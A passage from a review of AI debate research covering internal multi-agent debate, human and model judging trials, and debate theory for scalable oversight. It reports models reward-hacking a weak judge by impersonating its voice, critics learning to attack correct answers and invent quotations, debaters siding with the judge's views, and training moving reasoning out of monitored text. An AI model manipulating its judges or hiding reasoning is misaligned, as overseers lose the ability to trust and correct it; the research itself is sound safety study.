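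After 40 steps, the Qwen model first trained on dialogue scored about 38%, compared with 28% for the one first trained on monologue. A small Llama model learned more slowly, but by step 150 the gap was wider, with 40% for dialogue and 18% for monologue. The paper is inconsistent about what happened later. According to the main text, dialogue led to higher final accuracy, but according to a chart caption, the two versions eventually converge. The evidence that dialogue speeds up learning is therefore stronger than the evidence that it raises final accuracy.

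Besides turn-taking, the dialogues also showed the models how to correct errors. In one published example, the first character rejects the numbers 2 and 7 because it thinks they share a factor, and the second corrects it. The monologue on the same problem doesn't contain that mistake. Training on such corrections could explain faster learning without any need for separate characters. Monologues that include and correct the same errors would be a better control. The dialogues don't always contain a debate, either. In another example, three characters follow a series of ball swaps without disagreeing.

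Models that started on Countdown dialogues also learned to judge the truth of political claims faster than models with no preliminary training. This shows that the dialogues were useful preparation, but not that they were better than monologues. No one seems to have independently replicated these three experiments yet.

### Training one model on the outcome of debates

In *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) start from actual debates among several agents. They aim to keep the benefit of debate while using only one model call per question.

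First, several agents answer a question. If they disagree, each must name a possible error in its own answer, criticise the reasoning of two others, and add a new step of reasoning if it changes its answer. These rules are meant to stop agents from copying one another. Agents based on a small Qwen model gave in to others in 28% of debates when they used the earlier prompts of Du and colleagues. The debate ends when all agents agree or after five rounds. If they still disagree then, a majority vote decides the answer.

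The method then trains one model, using the debate's answer y* in place of an answer key. For a response y to question x, the reward is

r(x, y) = 2 × [answer matches y*] + 0.5 × [format is correct] + 0.5 × exp(−length/120)

Each square bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and length is counted in tokens. The newly trained model can then join the next round of debates.

The method stores a shortened version of the debate's reasoning, but the reward in this formula depends only on the answer, the format and brevity, not on whether the model reproduces that reasoning. A model could score well by learning which answers debates tend to reach, without learning to argue with itself. If the agents agree on a wrong answer, training reinforces it.

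After one round of training, all six models improved on GSM-Plus, a harder version of the GSM8K school mathematics test. Scores are in percent:

| Model | Alone, before training | Debate of three | Alone, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42.0 | 53.3 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61.8 | 68.0 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.6 | 74.2 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.8 | 77.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.7 | 51.1 | 53.8 |
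| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.6 | 60.8 | 66.2 |

The trained models scored an average of 8.92 points higher than the original models. Debate alone had gained about 6.5 points, so training preserved that improvement in a single call and added another 2.4. This is useful in practice because a three-way debate takes far more computation per question.

It is less clear that the improvement came from arguing. Srivastava and colleagues compared the trained models with the original models and with debates, but their main comparison doesn't include a model trained to match an ordinary majority vote. Choi and colleagues found that voting usually did at least as well as debate, so the answers from voting might have been equally good training targets. The format reward could also raise scores by making answers easier for the scoring software to read.

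The abstract reports an average gain of 5.8 points on "all other benchmarks", but in the body of the paper that figure refers only to models trained on GSM8K and tested on GSM-Plus. The individual results for that pairing give an average gain of 5.1 points. GSM8K and GSM-Plus are also closely related mathematics tests, so the gain is weak evidence of better general reasoning. Training on GSM8K produced smaller gains on other tests, averaging 2.5 points on the harder of two science tests and about 1.7 points on both the easier one and a common-sense test. The smallest Qwen model's score on the common-sense test fell by 2.2 points.

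The first round of training produced nearly all of the gains, and models with fewer than 3 billion parameters lost accuracy after the second. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen scored 2.4 points lower on GSM8K after one round. The researchers read the debates behind that result and found that the reasoning relied too heavily on shortcuts.

### Confidence in a defence and in an attack

If the text of a debate is a poor guide to a model's reasoning, the probability the model gives to each token it writes might be a better one. *The Confident Liar* tests whether higher probabilities go with better arguments. GPT-4o mini played both a constructor, which argued that a student's essay deserved a certain range of marks, and an auditor, which looked for flaws in that argument. GPT-5 mini rated each argument for following instructions, justifying its claims and citing evidence.

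Confidence correlated more strongly with the ratings for the constructor (0.34 on average) than for the auditor (0.18). The rater also flagged critical failures, including invented evidence and major internal contradictions. Confidence predicted these failures with an AUC of 80.4% for the constructor and 63.4% for the auditor, where 50% is no better than guessing. A prosecutor's confidence may therefore be a poor guide to whether its objection is sound. This is a problem for systems that give confident messages more weight, as Zhu and colleagues propose, if they use the same confidence scale for attack and defence.

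These figures are probably too high because the researchers measured confidence in many ways, such as over the opening or closing part of a response, and reported the strongest relationship for each role and rating. They also planned tests on mathematics and factual questions, but the results cover only essays, one debating model and one AI rater. The researchers don't report whether confident or highly rated arguments led to more accurate marks.

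### Whether the written argument decides the answer

A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects what determined the model's answer. *The Confident Liar* acknowledges that traces and token probabilities may both be unfaithful, and that a high rating could reward a justification the model produced after the fact. An internal debate can be unfaithful in the same way. Its prosecutor may raise a good objection and its judge may cite it, even though the model would have given the same answer without the objection.

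Kim and colleagues' intervention doesn't show that debate-like wording changes the answer, because strengthening a feature could change the wording and the answer separately. Earlier experiments suggest that the text's influence depends on where it comes in the trace. Chen and colleagues got more correct answers by restarting models just before an early mistake, so what a model has already written can affect its final answer. But when Scalena and colleagues altered numbers after a model's answer had settled, the answer rarely changed, so an objection near the end of a trace may have no effect on the answer.

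Researchers could test directly whether objections affect a model's answer by editing them. They could delete the prosecutor's argument, or replace it with an equally fluent but irrelevant one, and let the model continue. If the answer stayed the same, the original objection probably hadn't decided it. In a single trace, they could remove words like "wait" and "but" while keeping every calculation, then remove the calculations while keeping those words. If accuracy depended only on the calculations, the conversational wording would be mostly stylistic.

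Training can also remove the text that such tests rely on. The reward in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* favours short responses, and the fine-tuned version of Debate-of-Thoughts no longer wrote out its debates. When training moves reasoning out of the visible text, anyone who monitors the model by reading that text has less evidence.

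## Experiments in which humans or weaker models judge AI debates

In oversight debate, the arguments have to persuade a judge outside the system, so researchers can measure their effect by checking whether the judge gives better verdicts with the arguments than without them.

### Stories the judge hasn't read

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, set the pattern for most later trials. Their judges answered hard questions about science fiction stories that only the debaters had read. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one, and each debater had to defend one of them. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine, so a judge could trust the quoted words but not what a debater made of them. After every round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The judge's score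 was

log₂ p − 0.05t

where p is the final probability on the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge gets the best average score by reporting honest probabilities. For a judge at 80%, another round is worth its cost only if it is likely to raise p to about 83%.

In the consultancy condition, each adviser defended an answer chosen at random, so about half argued for a false one. Each adviser could write as much per round as two debaters combined. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings. If raters can't tell true answers from false ones, the model can learn to give false answers that sound right.

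When people, mostly university debaters, played the experts, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. With GPT-4 as the expert, the researchers found no difference between the two formats. The honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, and the consultant had obscured the evidence in 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts. These errors suggest that more skilled experts should make debate more reliable and consultancy less so.

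*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared debate between AI models with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is right half the time. For each argument, a model wrote 16 versions and another model picked the most persuasive, which requires no answer key. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and answers. Model judges scored 76%, 54% and 48%, so with consultancy they were right only slightly more often than if they had believed every consultant. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Debate helped because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones.

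The researchers trained 30 people as judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. The debaters exposed false arguments, but they also told the judges what was in the story.

Debate helped less in trials without this advantage. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates, without full access to the information, didn't help people answer questions about the same kind of text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and images. When judges could see everything the debaters saw, they weren't consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered alone.

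### Judges with beliefs of their own

A judge who hasn't read a story has no opinion about it, but people often do have opinions about public questions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged whether specific claims were true, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants, with access to reference sources, and judges could ask questions over three rounds. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each format. These are the percentages of correct judgments before and after:

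| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus view | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

The abstract reports that debate improved accuracy by 15.2% for judges who held the consensus view and 4.7% for sceptics. These figures are the differences between final accuracy with debate and with consultancy. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points, and the figures differ because consultancy lowered the consensus judges' accuracy and raised the sceptics'. The sceptics also started only about two to four points behind, so the claims were not a hard test of their false beliefs.

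Judges' confidence remained a poor indicator of the truth. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports five experiments with 507 people, covering ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each claim in three turns of up to 100 words each. The debaters had no text that the judges couldn't see, but they knew more than the judges did. About half of the judges began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

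Among judges who read a debate about a claim they had just assessed, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (from 38 to 53 of 92 people). With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8% (from 41 to 39 of 80). Only the debate group's change was statistically significant. However, that group started below chance, and people who had guessed badly would have moved back towards 50% just by guessing again. The two groups' final scores differ by nine percentage points, which chance could produce in groups of this size.

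In another experiment, judges read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. The researchers suggest that the correction carries over to related claims, but this result is weak evidence that it does.

Accuracy rose more when the researchers combined judges' verdicts and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. It did not improve when judges discussed the debate with one another (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after). An overseer could also act only on confident verdicts. Verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were 75.0% accurate, compared with 61.3% for all verdicts, but they made up just over a quarter of the total.

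### What the comparison with consultancy measures

The four main trials with human judges are more consistent when debate is compared with consultancy than when it is compared with no help:

| Trial | Before, or without help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61% to 63% | 60% | 70% |
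| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | 41% (debate), 51% (consultancy) | 49% | 58% |

Debate beat consultancy by nine or ten points in every row, but the trials differ too much for this to be more than a rough pattern. The gain over no help ranged from 7 points to about 34. It was smallest when judges already knew something about the subject. It was largest when the judge hadn't read the story, because even a dishonest expert had to reveal some of the text.

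Debate's advantage over consultancy depends heavily on how often the consultant is wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that in the early experiments, which found judges less accurate with consultancy than with debate, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Outside an experiment, a model might be right much more often.

Figures from Rahman and colleagues make it possible to estimate how much this matters. Judges were right in about 84% of sessions when the consultant defended the truth and 37% when it defended a falsehood. If 70% of consultants defended the truth, judges would be right

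0.70 × 84% + 0.30 × 37% ≈ 70%

of the time, the same as with debate. With consultants who were right nine times in ten, the figure would be 79%. The estimate assumes that judges wouldn't change how much they trusted the consultant. Even so, it suggests that debate is best understood as insurance against an adviser who may well be wrong or dishonest. For a mostly reliable adviser, giving the false answer an equally capable advocate could make the judge's verdicts worse.

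### When presentation sways the judge

The way an argument sounds can also persuade a judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, researchers rewrote one side's later speeches in debates about four detective stories. The new version gave early information undue weight, included logical fallacies, used professional jargon or was longer. The rewritten side accused the culprit in some debates and the innocent suspect in others. Each of 369 people then judged one debate.

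The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant by itself. The researchers had kept a rewritten debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and changed none in the opposite direction. The result therefore shows what selected manipulations can do, but it is little evidence of how often such tactics would arise in ordinary debates.

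Speaking order may have mattered more. People were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second, so the first speaker won about 60% of the time whichever side was telling the truth. But each story had a fixed speaking order, so this compares two pairs of stories, and one pair may have been harder.

The 88 people who correctly identified the rewritten side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. Telling judges to focus on physical evidence would be easy to test, but these results don't show that it would help, because people who reason well may do so anyway.

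### Debaters who believe what they argue

The case for oversight debate assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Most trials treat defending the wrong answer as lying, although a debater might sincerely believe it. To distinguish lying from sincere error, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, measured models' beliefs before the debates. They put 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions to four models five times each, then again in different words. They treated a model's usual answer as its belief and dropped every question on which any model changed its answer when the wording changed, which left 145 questions.

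With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, debaters won more often when they defended what they believed. But when GPT-5-chat compared one model's arguments for and against that model's belief, it tended to prefer the argument against, particularly for its clarity and relevance. When models could choose a side and were given a description of a judge who disagreed with them, they tended to choose the judge's side.

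Carro and colleagues take the first result as support for the assumption about lying. But the judge was also a language model, and it may have favoured the debaters' usual opinions, whoever defended them, because it already shared them. The questions also had no right answers, so the experiment can't show that the truth has an advantage. If sincerity makes debaters more persuasive, it would help a debater that believes something false just as much.

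The researchers also compared debates in which both sides wrote at once with debates in which the second speaker could read the first speaker's argument. Taking turns significantly favoured the second speaker. People judging the detective stories seemed to favour the first speaker, so a correction for speaking order that works for a model judge may not work for a person.

### Weaker models in place of people

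Human judges are slow and expensive, and training a model can require a huge number of verdicts. Weaker models are the obvious substitute. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, several models judged debates on the same ten subjects as the human judges did. These are some of their scores, in percent:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
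| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant, and they went in opposite directions, so the paper's title is too sweeping. Gemma's loss is consistent with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that a larger version of Gemma overreacted to contrary advice.

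Most of these judges probably knew the facts from training, so they had little to gain from the debates. This is a major difference from the trials by Khan and colleagues, where no person or model could know the story in advance. The gap in ability between debater and judge may also matter. The researchers suggest that a judge nearly as capable as the debaters has little to learn from them, while a very weak judge can't evaluate their arguments. They didn't vary the gap directly, so this is a guess.

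To make the judge models more like people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers assigned them true or false general beliefs in their instructions. Debate then reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% when its assigned belief was false and raised it from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true, so it seemed to strengthen whichever belief the model had been assigned. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief instead rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. But the researchers instructed judges both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if they heard strong reasons, so a judge that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction.

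Rahman and colleagues also gave some AI judges personas with the backgrounds and beliefs of particular kinds of people. After debate, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for AI judges without a persona. Higher accuracy is useful in a supervisor, but it makes a model a worse substitute for people in an experiment. To predict how people would respond to a debate, a model has to make the same mistakes as people on the same questions, which similar average accuracy doesn't establish.

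Adding more copies of one model didn't stop judges in the minority from giving up right answers more often than wrong ones. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, they gave up right answers in 16.5% of cases and wrong ones in 8.6%. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The mixed panels also had more varied personas, which may explain part of the improvement.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

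A judge can benefit from debate even when no information is hidden from it, if it can check the critic's claims. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule for changing coloured grids. A stronger model proposed a solution, and a copy of it acted as a critic that could either agree or object. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic. This is a fairer comparison than the usual consultancy, in which the model may have to argue for an answer it thinks is wrong.

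The weaker judge could see both the problem and the solution, and had to decide whether the solution was correct. The researchers measured this by macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for correct solutions and another for incorrect ones. They also examined samples of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem for itself:

| Debater and judge | Task | Debate's gain over consultancy | Judge checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
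|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Grids | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Grids | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised what the critic said instead of checking it. Because each pair met both conditions or neither, the experiment can't show whether either condition alone would be enough. The first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt.

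Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct ones about as often as before. This matters for training because accepting a wrong solution would reward a model for a mistake.

The critic's first statement produced nearly all the gain. Removing the later exchanges left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. On these tasks, someone who wants a reliable verdict could therefore ask for one independent critique instead of a full debate.

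### Training against a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues measured the quality of verdicts but didn't train a model on them. Training is a harder test because a model gets many chances to discover what fools the judge. It can then earn more reward without doing the task any better, which developers call reward hacking. An earlier experiment, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), trained debaters to defend assigned answers to questions about stories.

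Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition mathematics problems. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge, and the researchers used the answer key only to measure progress. In the baseline, the judge read a solution and decided whether its final answer was right. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic. The judge voted eight times on each problem. The solver's reward was the fraction of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the fraction against it.

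Without a critic, the solver learned to manipulate the judge. Its solutions used authoritative language, described problems as flawed and included comments written in the judge's voice. About 90% of solutions included this impersonation by 30% of the way through training. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed about the same, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, slightly above the baseline's 72.6% and below the 77.3% reached by a model trained with the answer key.

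Staying near the peak is more valuable than the extra two points, because without an answer key developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so don't know when to stop training. But some of this stability might come from slower learning, because the researchers reduced the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used only half of each batch to train the solver. A baseline slowed by the same amount would show how much the critic contributed.

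The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. The researchers then limited critiques to 150 words or fewer, which made subtle errors harder to explain. They think that a critic will exploit the judge unless something restrains it. When they told the critic to confirm correct solutions, it still learned to attack them, because agreeing with the solver earned it nothing. Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues (2026) saw a similar problem in a concurrent experiment, where accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with false objections.

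A weaker judge made the bluffing worse. When the judge couldn't reason privately and had to answer in fewer than 50 words, the critic often invented quotations or claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply made this judge more reliable and brought the solver's accuracy close to its level with the ordinary judge and no reply. Replies made no difference with the ordinary judge, which agrees with what Elasky and colleagues found. A reply therefore seems most useful when the judge can't check the critic's claims without help.

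Kenton and colleagues also trained the critic with the answer key. It learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when they rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing a weaker judge of the correct verdict.

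## What human oversight requires that internal debate lacks

Trials with human judges can show that debate sometimes helps, but not why anyone should trust its verdict on a question that nobody can check. The argument for that trust comes from theory, beginning with Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018). *AI safety via debate* proposed debate as a way to train AI systems rather than to get better answers from systems already trained.

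### How a limited judge can settle a large dispute

In the debate game proposed by Irving and colleagues, two agents see a question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each agent is trained to win. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, an agent facing a capable opponent does best by being honest. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test in each setting.

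A debate can be short because it follows only one line of argument. "AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which one agent recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They don't compare beaches or climates. An agent that switches to Hawaii halfway through loses, because it should have opened with its best answer. In internal debate, designers often want the agents to change their answers.

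Counting prime numbers shows how this works on a larger problem. Suppose an agent claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. It has to give a count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to 26. Because the total is wrong, at least one of the counts must be wrong too. If the agent claims 16 below 50 and 10 from 50 to 99, its opponent challenges the lower half, where the true count is 15. The agent then splits that half, and the opponent challenges one of the new counts. After about seven splits they disagree about a single number, perhaps 21, and the judge can settle the dispute by checking that it is divisible by 3. Doubling the range adds one split, so a dispute over a million numbers takes about 20.

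Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If both sides play perfectly, a judge with polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. "Polynomial" means that the requirement grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Without an opponent, a judge who can only check proposed solutions is restricted to NP, the problems whose solutions can be verified in polynomial time.

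Perfect play is a very strong assumption. In the example of counting primes, the opponent must know which half contains the false count, and for huge ranges no known method finds it quickly. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach it. In their own modest experiment, two agents revealed a few pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier. With six pixels, this raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

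### When neither side can find the flaw

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the obfuscated arguments problem, which arose when people debated physics questions under rules like these. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could find the mistake.

In a simple example, the debaters argue about a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains no factors. At least one of those claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which one to challenge. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would fool a judge, because the quick test is obviously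 easier than the search for factors.

The strategy they describe for ordinary questions is more worrying. The dishonest debater picks a plausible subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. It argues that this subclaim supports its answer, then repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and ten such subclaims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about one in a thousand. The false ones can support the wrong answer even though none looks suspicious.

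Long honest arguments look much like long dishonest ones. A dishonest opponent can object that an honest argument must contain a mistake somewhere, and the judge can't settle the matter by checking a few steps. Barnes and Christiano mapped out one honest argument and found that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

One response is to remove the need to search. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes protocols in which the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even if its computation is limited. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this is often impossible because an argument that is short in a form an AI can check may be far too long to produce in a form a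 human can check.

### Estimating where a flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the step-by-step search but changes the second debater's task. A prover breaks its answer into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true, without having to find the false one. The prover then chooses a subclaim to examine and predicts whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if the prediction is right, and loses if it is wrong. In the middle rounds, the error is the gap between the estimate for a claim and what the estimates for its parts imply, while in the last round the estimate is compared with the human's judgment.

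Suppose an answer needs ten subclaims to be true, and exactly one is false, but neither the prover nor the estimator can identify which. The estimator can give the answer a probability near zero and each subclaim 90%, which is consistent because one subclaim is always false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw again among ten smaller parts, the next error is about 0.01. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

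The method can also reject an honest prover's true argument. If all ten subclaims are true, a dishonest estimator can give the same figures, and the honest prover can show only that each is slightly too low. The protocol can't distinguish this case from the previous one, so it rejects both arguments. To be accepted, a true argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number ρ. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For the argument that needs all ten subclaims, ρ is 10. If the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do, ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

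Instability leads the protocol to reject true arguments, not accept false ones, so it makes the protocol less useful rather than less safe. Long mathematical proofs often depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest writing them in a form that a computer program can verify and using debate for the less exact claims.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so a particular verdict can be wrong. It assumes that the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then finds a good reply. The proof shows that a reasonably small estimator can do this, but its method for constructing one needs the true answers and couldn't be run in practice, so training would have to find such an estimator another way. An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. The current version corrects the error.

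### A simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The defender splits a claim into subclaims and states which are true. The challenger can then show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case the defender loses at once. Alternatively, the challenger can pick a subclaim at random for closer examination, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument.

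Suppose the claim is that most of 99 research papers support a statistical method, and the defender lists 66 that do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support the method, so at least 17 of the 66 are wrongly listed. A challenger who has no idea which ones are wrong can pick a paper at random and find an error at least about 26% of the time. If the defender listed only 50 papers, a single error could overturn the majority, and a random pick would find it only 2% of the time. The challenger could then win by objecting that the argument is too sensitive to a single error.

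If the debaters split a claim d times before a human judges the last piece, one debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three splits, that minimum is 1 in 64. About 190 debates would give a 95% chance of catching the falsehood, with at most one human judgment in each. If every split produced 99 parts, checking everything would take about 970,000 judgments.

This guarantee holds for each question, whereas the earlier one held only on average. Honesty is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training more stable. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it can consult human judgment only by asking questions. To go further, researchers would have to make more assumptions about how people judge.

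The paper is theoretical, and its proof assumes that the human judges the final pieces correctly and that everyone accepts the rule for combining them. Such a rule can be hard to find. If the 66 papers all use one faulty dataset, their number makes the evidence look stronger than it is. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that existing debate protocols may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

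### The premises of the guarantee

The theory of debate depends on more than disagreement between two sides. Each side must be rewarded for winning, the judge must be right about small steps, lies must be harder to defend than to expose, and the verdict must affect how the system is trained or used. These conditions apply differently depending on whether internal debate runs on prompts alone or uses roles that a developer has trained with rewards.

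Human oversight through debate requires a reward for winning, which internal debate lacks when it relies on prompts alone. A prompt can tell a prosecutor to win, but losing doesn't change the model's weights. Some of the defenders in the experiments by Fang and colleagues abandoned true answers, and nothing in the debate made them less likely to do so again. Training can supply that incentive, but not every reward does. *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* rewards a model for matching the answer the debate reached, so no role gains by exposing a mistake in that answer. If one model plays both sides, each side's reward must apply only to its own text, because a win of +1 and a loss of −1 added over the whole transcript would cancel out and teach the model nothing.

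Assigning sides can also train a model to argue against the truth. A prosecutor that must attack every answer has to attack correct ones too, and rewarding it for winning would make it better at this. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained did learn to attack correct solutions. Irving and colleagues let both agents defend the same answer, partly to avoid training either to deceive.

Human oversight requires a sound judge. An AI judge can decide something as small as whether 21 is prime, but most internal debates never reduce a dispute that far. The judge instead reads two whole arguments and rules on the whole question, which is the difficulty the theory of debate was designed to avoid. Training can make this problem worse, because the roles may learn to argue whatever convinces the judge. Human judges aren't automatically sound either. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable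 oversight* models a person's answers as random draws that may also be systematically wrong. Asking again can average out random mistakes, but a protocol has to withstand systematic ones in some other way.

**An advantage for the truth.** The premise that truth has an advantage in debate can still hold when one model argues both sides. Irving and colleagues also planned to train their agents by self-play, in which a system improves by playing against itself, and equal opponents make the liar less likely to win through greater skill. But the honest side still has to find the flaw in the liar's argument, and a model that can't find it as defender probably can't find it as prosecutor. Training against an opponent could make the model better at finding flaws, although obfuscated arguments would remain a problem.

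The theory of debate assumes that the verdict has consequences. Internal debate run by prompts partly meets this premise, because the verdict becomes the system's answer, but it improves one answer at most and leaves the model unchanged. Irving and colleagues instead use debate during training, so that the system learns to give answers that survive debate and can later answer without debating. Training through internal debate also changes the model, but if the judge is another copy with the same blind spots, the training can reinforce their shared mistakes.

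Even oversight debate doesn't yet satisfy all of these conditions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer might argue that an AI research agent is safe because it was trained through debate. The developer would need good human judgments, a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments, and evidence that the debaters hadn't deliberately avoided winning strategies during training. The developer would also have to continue the training during use, in a setting where a few mistakes do little harm. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind yet.

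### A false belief that all three roles hold

Suppose a museum asks an AI system why the panes of a 300-year-old window are thicker at the bottom. The reason is that glassmakers of the time couldn't make even sheets, and glaziers often put the thicker edge at the bottom. Current models probably get this right, but suppose this one treats the popular story that glass slowly flows downwards as true, and plays the defender, the prosecutor and the judge.

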